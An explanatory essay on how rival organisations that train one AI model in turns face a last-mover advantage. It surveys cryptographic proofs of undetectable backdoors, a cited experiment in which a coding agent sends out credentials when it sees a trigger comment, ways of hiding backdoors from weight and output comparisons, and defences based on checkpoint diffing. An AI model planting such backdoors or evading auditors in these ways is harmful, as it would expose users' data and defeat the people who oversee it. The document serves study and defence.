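# Last-mover advantage when rivals train a shared AI model in turns

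## How rivals can train one model in turns

Several organisations can train a single AI model in turns, each continuing from where the previous one stopped. If they do not trust one another, the order matters. The last mover, which makes the final change before anyone uses the model, can add hidden behaviour when nobody else has a turn left. This opportunity is the last-mover advantage. Little research deals with rivals in exactly this position. Most of the evidence comes from cryptography, software supply-chain security, and distributed learning, in which many computers or organisations train one model together.

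### What passes from one party to the next

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. Kimi K2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion weights, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). At two bytes each, they would fill about two terabytes of disk.

Nobody picks these numbers by hand. A training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures how wrong the output is (the loss), and calculates for every weight which way to move it so that the loss falls. Then it moves all of them a little:

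new θ = old θ − η × g

Here θ is the list of all the model's weights. The gradient g measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and the learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times. During the run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment of training. A checkpoint often includes the optimizer's state, the running averages of recent gradients that the program needs to resume training smoothly. Because a checkpoint is an ordinary file, a developer can hand over a half-trained model by sending that file.

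Training usually comes in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training as exposing a model to billions or trillions of examples, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model for particular uses. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead. In the version Cursor describes for coding, the system picks a problem, has the model attempt it several times, and adjusts the model's weights according to how good each solution was.

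A trainer can also use any of these stages to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the trainer chose, called the trigger. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted one in an agent that repairs software. When the code or task description contained a certain comment, the agent issued a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside server. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Immediately after planting, the rate was 100% on 100 test cases. At every check during later reinforcement learning, the agent issued the command in none of the 100 matching cases without the comment.

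### Why rivals would want a joint model

The most obvious reason for rivals to share a model is to pool resources. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, two companies that each trail the leader by a month merge to catch up. They agree on one company's model as the flagship, and the other company's shareholders receive 40% of the merged firm. In the same story, an American AI system and a Chinese one also merge, so that neither can defect. Their joint entity consists of hundreds of thousands of copies of both, working side by side. This avoids the harder case, in which each system would have to run on weights that the other wrote.

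A more theoretical motive goes back to Wei Dai's (2008) mailing-list message *trade or merge?*. Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade, but they must pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows things that the other does not. If they merge instead, they avoid some of those costs but take on agency costs, the continuing losses that arise when people who act for an organisation also pursue their own interests. Dai suggested that two AIs could avoid agency costs by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of their own, then transferring everything they own to it. Each would only have to verify during construction that the new AI would pursue the agreed goal. Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI runs.

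In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai added that if merging is easy and useful, an AI that cannot merge is at a disadvantage. For example, an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it would seemingly be unable to merge with an AI that does not accept such control, or accepts it in a different form.

In the 2008 message, Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to share a common goal. They might need a trusted third party to verify and enforce the agreement, so the process could stall when only two groups remain and there is no third party. Two rival developers without a common overseer are in that position from the start.

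A later forum exchange added a little detail about the construction phase. The two AIs would bargain until they agreed on a joint decision procedure, build a new AI while each monitored the work, hand over their resources, and shut down. A sceptical participant asked for two small programs that do this. The reply assumed a secure construction service that takes a program from each player and builds a machine that runs it. But both sides would already have to trust that service, so the example doesn't show how they could establish trust. It also assumes that the design is a program both sides can compare. A neural network is produced by a long series of small numerical corrections, so a rival monitoring the process would see many numbers change but would have no such program to compare.

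### Parties A and B

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell coding assistants. Each has private code that would make a good training set, and neither will show it to the other. They agree to build one model that both will use, starting from weights they both already hold. A trains the model for three weeks and sends its checkpoint to B. B then trains it for another three weeks and sends the result back.

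A staged run of any length has the form

θ0 → θ1 → … → θT

where θ0 is the starting point and θT is the set of weights that goes into use. Each arrow is a turn, a stretch of training during which one party alone changes the shared weights. For A and B there are two arrows. A controls the step from θ0 to θ1, and B controls the step from θ1 to θ2. If B keeps to the agreement, then θ2 = F(θ1, D, s), where F is B's training program, D is B's data, and s is the seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices.

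| Item | What A sees | What B sees |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights θ0 | Yes | Yes |
| A's data, code and seed | Yes | No |
| Weights θ1 | Yes, as the outgoing file | Yes, as the incoming file |
| B's data, code and seed | No | Yes |
| Final weights θ2 | Yes, after B has finished | Yes, as the outgoing file |

The two columns are nearly symmetric. Each party knows its own data and code, the weights it received and the weights it passed on, and in this small example each also ends up with a full set of checkpoints. The parties differ in what they can still do. B has three weeks of training ahead when it receives θ1, whereas A can only accept or refuse θ2. If A refuses, it falls back on θ1 and loses everything B contributed.

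Zhan and colleagues write their experiment as a chain of arrows. The attacker controls the first arrow and an unsuspecting developer controls the later ones, so the attacker is in A's position. Supply-chain research is often about what an early party like A can leave behind.

### A present-day case: Composer 2

Different firms already train the same model in sequence at full scale. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning that its maker has put the numerical weights up for public download (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The American company behind the coding tool Cursor compared base models on internal tests and chose Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own model, Composer 2. Cursor first continued the pre-training on data that was mostly code. Most of this training used passages of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), followed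 by a shorter phase with passages of up to 256,000 tokens. Cursor then did a brief round of supervised fine-tuning and, finally, reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks, which updated all the weights.

In the notation above, Moonshot controls the first arrow and Cursor controls the rest. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that, according to Cursor's Lee Robinson, only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base. Cursor did not mention Kimi at launch and confirmed using it after users spotted references to it. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks AI's hosted platform as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

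This case only loosely matches that of A and B. Moonshot does not depend on Composer 2, so it had little reason to care what Cursor might have hidden there. The suspicion fell instead on the Chinese models that companies like Cursor build on. In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. It added that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The committees examined the practices of three companies, including Cursor's developer, Anysphere. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told the committees it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical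 risk. By then Cursor belonged to SpaceX and was working with its new owner on the Grok models, which compete with Moonshot's. The case shows that one firm can take over another's weights and train them heavily, and that distrust can follow, but it doesn't show how a last mover behaves toward a partner who must live with the result.

### A larger share, or a secret

Going last can give a rival two advantages, which are easy to confuse. The first is a larger share of the model's visible behaviour. Composer 2 is a specialised coding model because Cursor used its turns to train it on code. Training on new data can also erode what a model learned before, which researchers call forgetting. If B goes second, the joint assistant may therefore recommend B's software libraries more often than A's, even if B did nothing underhand. A can detect this by giving θ1 and θ2 the same thousand tasks and counting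 the recommendations. It can then ask for compensation or for more training on its own data. In Dai's picture, where the joint AI pursues an average of two sets of goals, the average has moved toward B by an amount that A can at least estimate.

The other is the chance to hide something. Suppose θ2 passes all of A's tests and recommends both companies' libraries in the agreed proportion, but contains a backdoor that leaks the source code of A's customers on a trigger known only to B. A's count of recommendations would be correct, and averaging over more ordinary inputs would not reveal the backdoor, because the leak does not occur on those inputs.

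Visible and hidden advantages also have different remedies. A longer first turn might restore A's share of the visible behaviour, but B could still plant a backdoor afterwards. Strict checks on B's turn might rule out the backdoor but leave B with the larger share of the visible behaviour. In the narrow sense, the last-mover problem concerns the hidden advantage.

### The argument in three premises

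The basic argument is short. It is a derivation from the set-up above, and no experiment with real rivals stands behind it.

1. The last mover can write any weights it likes.
2. Inspection of the final weights cannot rule out hidden behaviour.
3. No later turn can undo what the last mover did.

If all three premises hold, B can leave something in θ2 that A can't keep out or remove. Whether B would do so depends on what it stands to gain and what it would lose if discovered. The following sections test each premise.

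The first premise holds because any list of numbers of the right length will load and run as a model, so B can promise to compute F(θ1, D, s) and send back something else. B could train honestly for three weeks and add a backdoor in the final hour. It could also discard A's work and send a model from elsewhere, though A would probably notice if everything it had taught the model were gone. The premise weakens if A can check B's training against a record, for instance by rerunning part of it or by using a protocol such as the one in *Training Witnesses* (2026), which lets an outsider check a run without trusting whoever ran it.

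*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) support the second premise with proofs for particular kinds of model. The premise requires only that A can't conclude the model is clean when a check finds no backdoor, so it can hold even if A would catch a clumsy one.

Premise three looks true by definition, since the last mover is whoever makes the final change before use. A might insist on another turn to train the model further on its own data and gradually remove whatever B had planted. But then A would be the last mover, and B would have to wonder what A had added in that turn. B could then demand another turn, and A another after that. Extra turns only change who moves last, as long as one party alone produces the final weights and the other can't check how it trained them.

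## What a final update can hide

The second premise of the last-mover argument is that A can't establish that θ2 is clean, however long it studies the weights. Cryptographers have proved several results of this kind, which differ considerably in the models they cover and in how much of the model an inspector may see. Most concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, rather than assistants that write code.

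### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, provides the basic definitions. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But a dishonest firm could build in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few of the application's least significant digits, and then sell that service to applicants.

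Three algorithms describe the situation. Train is the honest procedure, which takes examples and returns a classifier h. Backdoor is the dishonest substitute, which returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret, the backdoor key bk. Activate takes an input x and the key, and computes a slightly altered input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), where x′ = Activate(x; bk) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ

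Here +1 and −1 are the two possible answers, and γ is the maximum distance allowed between x and x′. This trigger is more flexible than the fixed comment in Zhan and colleagues' experiment because Activate can compute a new alteration for each input.

Nothing so far prevents h̃ from looking suspicious. To define undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tester who receives one model and has to guess whether it came from Train or from Backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester T,

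|Pr[T accepts h] − Pr[T accepts h̃]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

The number n is a security parameter, roughly the length of the secret in bits. The right-hand side is a quantity that eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, which rules out trying all 2ⁿ possible secrets.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what T can inspect. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can detect it by only submitting inputs and reading outputs. It is white-box undetectable if efficient testers still can't detect it when they can read every weight and connection in the model. A is a white-box tester because it holds the file θ2. If the joint model ran only on B's servers, A would be a black-box tester. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker guarantee, against testers who see only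 averages over ordinary data. A runs this kind of test when it counts how often the assistant recommends each company's libraries.

If Train produces accurate models, Backdoor must too, because otherwise a simple accuracy check would distinguish them. Inputs that trigger the backdoor must therefore be extremely rare in ordinary data.

### A backdoor that checks for a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor that uses no cryptography. The classifier takes a long list of numbers as input. The planter divides the list into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. An added piece of network checks whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. If all n results match the secret string, the network replaces its usual answer with the one encoded in a designated entry of the input. Otherwise it answers as before.

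A given input matches a randomly chosen secret with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 128, the chance that any of a billion billion test queries triggers the backdoor is about 3 in 10²¹. But anyone who knows the secret can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group.

The secret is stored in the network, so anyone who inspects the network can find it. Digital signatures solve this problem. The owner signs a message with a secret signing key, and anyone with the public verification key can check the signature but can't produce a valid one. Software companies use signatures to prove that an update comes from them.

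In the full construction, the model treats every input as a message w, a single bit y and a string σ that might be a signature:

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The planter puts the verification key in the model and keeps the signing key. To trigger the backdoor, the planter chooses the answer y, signs the pair (w, y) and writes the result into the input. If the signature is n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

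The construction adds a check to any finished classifier h, however h was produced, without access to the training data. B, as the last mover, can therefore use it without knowing anything about A's private code.

The guarantee is stronger than black-box undetectability. Even if A could query both the honest model h and the altered model h̃ as often as it liked, it could not find an input on which they differ, because any such input would contain a forged signature. Reading the full description of h̃ wouldn't help A find one, since the description contains the verification key but not the signing key. Companies often look for hidden behaviour by having people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave. An efficient search of this kind has at most a negligible chance of finding an input that triggers this backdoor.

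The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the standard candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but digital signatures could not be secure without them. The construction works with essentially any signature scheme, so if cryptographers broke one, B could use another.

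### Keeping the backdoor to oneself

The signature construction is also what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicable, meaning that seeing the backdoor in use does not help anyone else use it. The formal definition compares an attacker who has only the model with one who can also request triggered versions of inputs of its choice, as many as efficient computation allows. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples raise the chance of producing a new triggered input by at most a negligible amount.

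The definition has to be comparative because ordinary classifiers already have adversarial examples, inputs that are misclassified after a small change. Anyone might find some without knowing about the backdoor, so the definition can't require that an attacker never succeeds.

Non-replicability matters more to A and B than to the bank and its supplier, because B will use the joint model too. If A found one of B's triggered inputs in its logs and could learn from it how to make others, A could use the backdoor against B's customers. A signature is valid only for its own message, so A can't do this. But A could still run the captured input and a slightly different one through θ2, see the answer change, and confront B with the result.

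### What a reader of the network might notice

The signature construction protects B much less against A, which has the weights. The altered network runs a signature checker alongside the original classifier, and a switch determines which one's answer is used. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide this machinery, and they accept that someone with the model may work out that it has a backdoor. If A found the checker, it would also have the verification key. It could then block incoming requests that carry valid signatures, even though it could not create a valid signature itself.

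It is hard to say how easy the checker would be to spot. With certain signature schemes, it fits into a four-layer network, so a deeper classifier would need no extra layers. Goldwasser and colleagues think such a checker would look more like a naturally trained network than a general-purpose circuit would, but they can't prove it.

A might also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method in which the user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the alteration that triggers the backdoor, the original input x and the altered input x′ give nearly the same average. The proof holds for any model, including a malicious one, but it requires the correct answers and the distribution of inputs to vary smoothly.

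More noise also makes the answers less accurate. And if B knows how much noise A will add, B can prepare a larger alteration or encode the signature so that it survives the noise. Noise is a more basic problem for a coding assistant, because changing a few characters at random can stop a working program from running.

### White-box proofs begin with random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues do prove white-box undetectability, but for a much simpler kind of model. A random Fourier feature classifier has a single hidden layer. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random and leaves them alone, so training adjusts only the weights wᵢ that combine its outputs:

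h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and bᵢ is a random shift. To compute ⟨gᵢ, x⟩, the network multiplies each number in gᵢ by the matching number in x and adds the products.

A dishonest trainer draws the lists gᵢ from a slightly different distribution. It first picks a secret list bk, then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ comes very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding bk to any input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign:

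cos(2π(⟨g, x + bk⟩ + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

Every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer, unless the sum was already very close to zero. The trainer otherwise follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. Even an inspector who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers can't efficiently tell that anything is wrong.

The concealment rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Along the secret direction, the lists gᵢ cluster in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Without the secret, it is infeasible to tell these lists from ordinary random ones. An efficient way to do so would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that, for lattices in general, at least one of two problems is too hard for even a quantum computer to solve efficiently: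 estimating the length of the shortest step between grid points, or finding a full set of nearly shortest steps in independent directions. The quantum attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 does not affect this assumption, because it exploits the special algebraic structure of certain lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on systems built from unstructured lattices.

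This backdoor is hard to detect but easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can subtract one from the other to get the key. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa raise the more serious objection that an outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. The backdoor therefore gives its planter no exclusive power, even if it stays hidden.

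Their own construction does provide exclusive power, and it works for deep networks. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses the input and stays frozen during training. The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The planter obtains a secret list z that can be added to any input, changing it substantially while leaving the model's output almost the same. This differs from the loan example, where the key changes the answer. An attacker could use z to alter an input without triggering the change in output that the model ought to produce.

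No test can tell the altered model from an honest one with an advantage greater than roughly one divided by the square root of the compression ratio. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, the limit is about one tenth, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This bound is much looser than the negligible advantage in Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, but it holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. The cryptographic assumptions are needed only to prove that nobody else can efficiently find inputs with the same effect.

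Both of these white-box constructions tamper with the random numbers that set the first layer before training begins, so they suit whoever starts the run, not B, who inherits that layer from A. If B drew a new one, A could see that the first layer in θ2 no longer matched the one in θ1.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable under a natural training procedure. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, achieve both, provided that the honest trainer also obfuscates the finished model by rewriting it in a form that computes the same answers but is very hard to understand.

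The method is indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Kalavasis and colleagues show how to convert a neural network into a logical circuit, obfuscate the circuit and convert it back into a network. A backdoor planted during this process is white-box undetectable, because the honest and dishonest models are both obfuscated. The proof assumes one-way functions as well as indistinguishability obfuscation, and it applies to any training method that ends with this step.

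They extend the result to language models. The classifier version hides its signal in the least significant digits of the input, which text doesn't have, so they use steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. They assume that a suitable steganographic function is available and describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues judge these constructions far from practical and point out that the honest models are also less natural, since they must contain obfuscated circuits too.

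Whether A and B have agreed to obfuscate their model matters more here than how much computation obfuscation takes. If they had agreed on an ordinary network and B returned an obfuscated one, A would notice at once. But they might agree on obfuscation to keep their code private, since Kalavasis and colleagues point out that weights can reveal parts of the training data. Whoever obfuscated the joint model would then make the last change, in exactly the setting that the theorem covers. This is an inference from the theorem, and indistinguishability obfuscation is still too inefficient for anyone to try it on a large model.

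| Construction | Point of tampering | What the tester may see | Assumption behind the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | After training | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Before training | The whole model | General lattice problems |
| Frozen random first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Before training | The whole model | None |
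| Obfuscated network (Kalavasis and colleagues) | After training, during obfuscation | The whole model | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |

### A last mover who may only fine-tune

The table doesn't cover the realistic case, in which A and B have agreed on an architecture (the fixed arrangement of layers and connections) and B is supposed to change the weights only by further training. Whether the proofs apply to B then depends on how much freedom B really has to change the model.

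Suppose B must keep the agreed architecture but can set the weights to any values. B can't add a separate signature checker, so it would have to build one from the network's existing units. Goldwasser and colleagues expect a checker to add little overhead to a large network, and a model with a trillion weights may well have room. But repurposing existing units could slightly change the model's ordinary answers, while the proof requires the altered model to match the original exactly except where a valid signature appears. A might plausibly attribute such small differences to B's legitimate training, since it has no honest version of θ2 for comparison, but the signature theorem doesn't establish this.

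White-box undetectability also requires a description of what honest weights look like. This is easy for random features, because the honest first layer follows a known bell curve. But the weights of a pre-trained model follow no distribution that anyone can write down, as Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. The same is true of θ2, which depends on B's data and seed, and A knows neither. A's inspection is therefore harder, because A has no exact standard against which to judge the weights. It is also harder to prove undetectability, because nobody can show that two distributions are indistinguishable without first saying what they are.

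Two papers from May 2026 come closer to B's position. Choudhary and colleagues work with already-trained image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe their result as computational undetectability, meaning that it holds against efficient testers, and say that it rests on sparse PCA, the problem of finding the few coordinates, among very many, in which random-looking data vary slightly too much. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also deals with modern classifiers, and its backdoors reportedly held up in experiments against several defences applied after training. Neither result is a proof for an assistant like the one A and B are building, because an image classifier gives one answer per picture, whereas a coding assistant writes long programs and runs commands.

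If A can check B's training, B has to run the agreed program and can choose only the data. That probably rules out the signature construction. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that cryptographic schemes rely on exact arithmetic in rigid structures, which models that learn from noisy data do not easily express. B could still plant a simpler backdoor by adding suitable examples to its data, but Goldwasser and colleagues do not expect that kind of tampering to be undetectable, citing statistical methods that look for the traces poisoned data leave in a model. No theorem guarantees that a trigger like the comment in Zhan and colleagues' experiment would stay hidden from an inspector with the weights, and anyone who saw the trigger could copy it.

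## What comparing checkpoints can reveal

Whether A could find a simple backdoor in θ2 is an empirical question, but A has an advantage over most inspectors because it kept a copy of θ1. It can subtract one set of weights from the other, run both models on the same input, and attribute every difference to B's turn. In a longer run, whoever hands over θ(T−1) and gets θT back can do the same. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing.

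A customer who downloads only θ2 has no earlier version to compare it with. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) put defenders in that position, training about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The defender could read the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The simplest method worked best. It inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the misbehaviour followed. This singled out the planted trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but Hughes and colleagues had included the trigger among the candidates. Methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found it, and instead produced strings that broke the model's safety training in general.

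Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, also needs only the final model. It tries to extract poisoned training examples that the model has memorised, then looks for strings that recur in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

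### Architecture and file structure

A model consists of named arrays of numbers and files that describe the architecture and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. After an honest turn, every array has the same name and shape as before, and the tokenizer is unchanged unless the parties agreed otherwise. If B promised to freeze some layers, those layers match θ1 bit for bit. A program can check these properties in minutes.

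This check would immediately reveal an extra layer or a program file that runs when the model loads, so it would expose the crudest version of the signature backdoor. But it can't reveal a backdoor that B trained into the existing weights.

### The size and rank of the weight change

For each weight matrix, A can calculate ΔW = W₂ − W₁, where W₁ is the matrix in θ1 and W₂ is the same matrix in θ2. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the change into simple terms, with the strongest first:

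ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When the matrix's input resembles the pattern v₁, the first term adds the direction u₁ to the output with strength σ₁. The number of terms is the rank of the change.

The size and rank of an honest change depend on how B trained. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original matrix unchanged and trains a small add-on whose rank the trainer fixes in advance, for example at 8. If B reports using one rank-8 add-on but a matrix has changed with rank 200, beyond what rounding explains, B would need to explain the discrepancy. Full fine-tuning can spread the change over many directions, so three honest weeks of it could produce a large change of high rank. A could then learn little from size and rank alone and would have to find out what the strongest directions do.

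Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. Their program records how closely the model's internal signals line up with each direction during ordinary requests, then flags any request whose measurements fall outside the recorded range. They tested it on nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which complied with harmful requests when the request contained a trigger. The program flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions for eight of them and 67% for the ninth, probably because the ninth's trigger words were also common in ordinary requests. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary requests.

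These rates are per request, not per model, so on a service with a million requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would mean 5,000 false alarms daily. The method also can't reveal a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. It could still suit A, because an attack on A's customers would pass through A's servers.

Zhong and Raghunathan also examined the ordinary instruction-tuned models OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest directions related to topics such as translation, mathematics, refusals and emoji, and did not reflect the make-up of the training data. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of OLMo's fine-tuning examples and produced three directions, whereas political content made up about 2% to 4% and produced none. So A can't infer how visible a hidden behaviour will be from how many examples B used to teach it.

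A direction is easier to interpret when A can translate it into words. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) did this for five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One backdoor made the model bring up whales when it saw a certain string, and another made it speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he was the topic. They trained one of the five in two ways and added a stealthier version of each model, which gave 12 test settings. Each comparison method ranked about 72,600 words. The best method estimated how the strongest weight changes would affect the model's output, and in 11 of the 12 settings it ranked a word connected with the hidden behaviour in the top ten.

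That is a strong result, but it doesn't measure how often A would detect a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, whereas A would have to notice "whale" on a list that also contained "the", "for" and stray letters. They also trained a clean control for each backdoor, using the same prompts with normal answers. For the LoRA version of a backdoor that switched off refusals, refusal words ranked just as high on the control's list. The comparison revealed that the training involved refusals, which was true of both models.

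Petrowitsch and colleagues also found two ways to defeat the weight comparison. The first relies on the fact that a layer's hidden units can be reordered, along with their connecting weights, without changing the model's answers. When they reordered and rescaled the units in the whale model, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st place to 101st. When they instead trained only the matrices that read a layer's input and left those that write its output unchanged, it fell to 261st. Honest training doesn't require shuffling units, so A would probably notice that θ2 was implausibly far from θ1. A might then undo the shuffle by pairing each unit with its closest match in θ1, though this remedy is an inference from how the trick works.

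### Outputs on a shared test set

After an honest turn, the model's answers change mostly where B's data is relevant. It gets better at the tasks B trained it on and perhaps recommends B's libraries more often. A should look more closely at changes unrelated to B's stated data, such as a new way of handling passwords. But A can find a backdoor from answers alone only if a test happens to contain the trigger. If the backdoor uses the signature construction, even unlimited queries to both models would not help A find it.

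The model also calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary before it picks the next one. Training can raise a token's score without making the model choose it. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran the original and fine-tuned models on the opening tokens of ordinary texts, listed the tokens whose scores had risen most at each position, and counted which ones came up most often. They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and then to hide those beliefs. The list still contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs.

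The choice of text affects what a comparison reveals. With Spanish and multilingual texts, the comparison turned up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. A would also want to include plenty of code.

These scores can pick up behavior that doesn't appear in a model's ordinary answers. The whale model in Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiment mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to ordinary ones, yet Diff Mining ranked a whale word first. A stealthier version was trained with a penalty for giving whale words any noticeable probability on ordinary prompts. Its highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd place in Diff Mining's list, while the weight comparison still ranked a whale word first. To hide a behavior this way, an attacker needs to know which words an auditor will look for, and B would know what it had planted.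 A would do well to compare both weights and outputs, though a model built to evade both comparisons could still get through.

### Internal activations on ordinary text

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of an original model and its fine-tuned version on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. They averaged the difference at a middle layer and translated it into words. They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, which exaggerated what the training had taught it. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking answered unrelated questions with cake recipes.

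Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned versions of seven existing models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They had trained 20 of the versions on false facts, and other teams had made the rest. An AI agent that received the activation results and could send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without those results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. All 33 versions had a narrow aim to find, so the test didn't measure false alarms. When the team examined models with broad chat training, the activation differences contained little or no readable trace of it. A broad, honest turn by B might also leave little or no readable trace, so a strong average shift toward one subject would stand out.

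*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses activations in a way that suits A better. The method trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model picks up the changes that show on ordinary text, so any large difference that remains on other prompts may point to hidden behaviour. A could train θ1 as the clean model, which would remove much of B's legitimate change from the comparison. But A's prompts wouldn't include B's private code, so skills that B had honestly taught the model might also look suspicious.

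Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much difference remained, then scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. For four backdoors they had planted in Qwen2.5-7B, the scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.78, compared with about 0.18 to 0.31 for a random order. The triggers were mostly topics or situations, and the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to them in meaning. For another team's model, whose trigger was a fixed string, the score was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. A comment in a piece of code is closer to a fixed string than to a topic or situation. When the researchers tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

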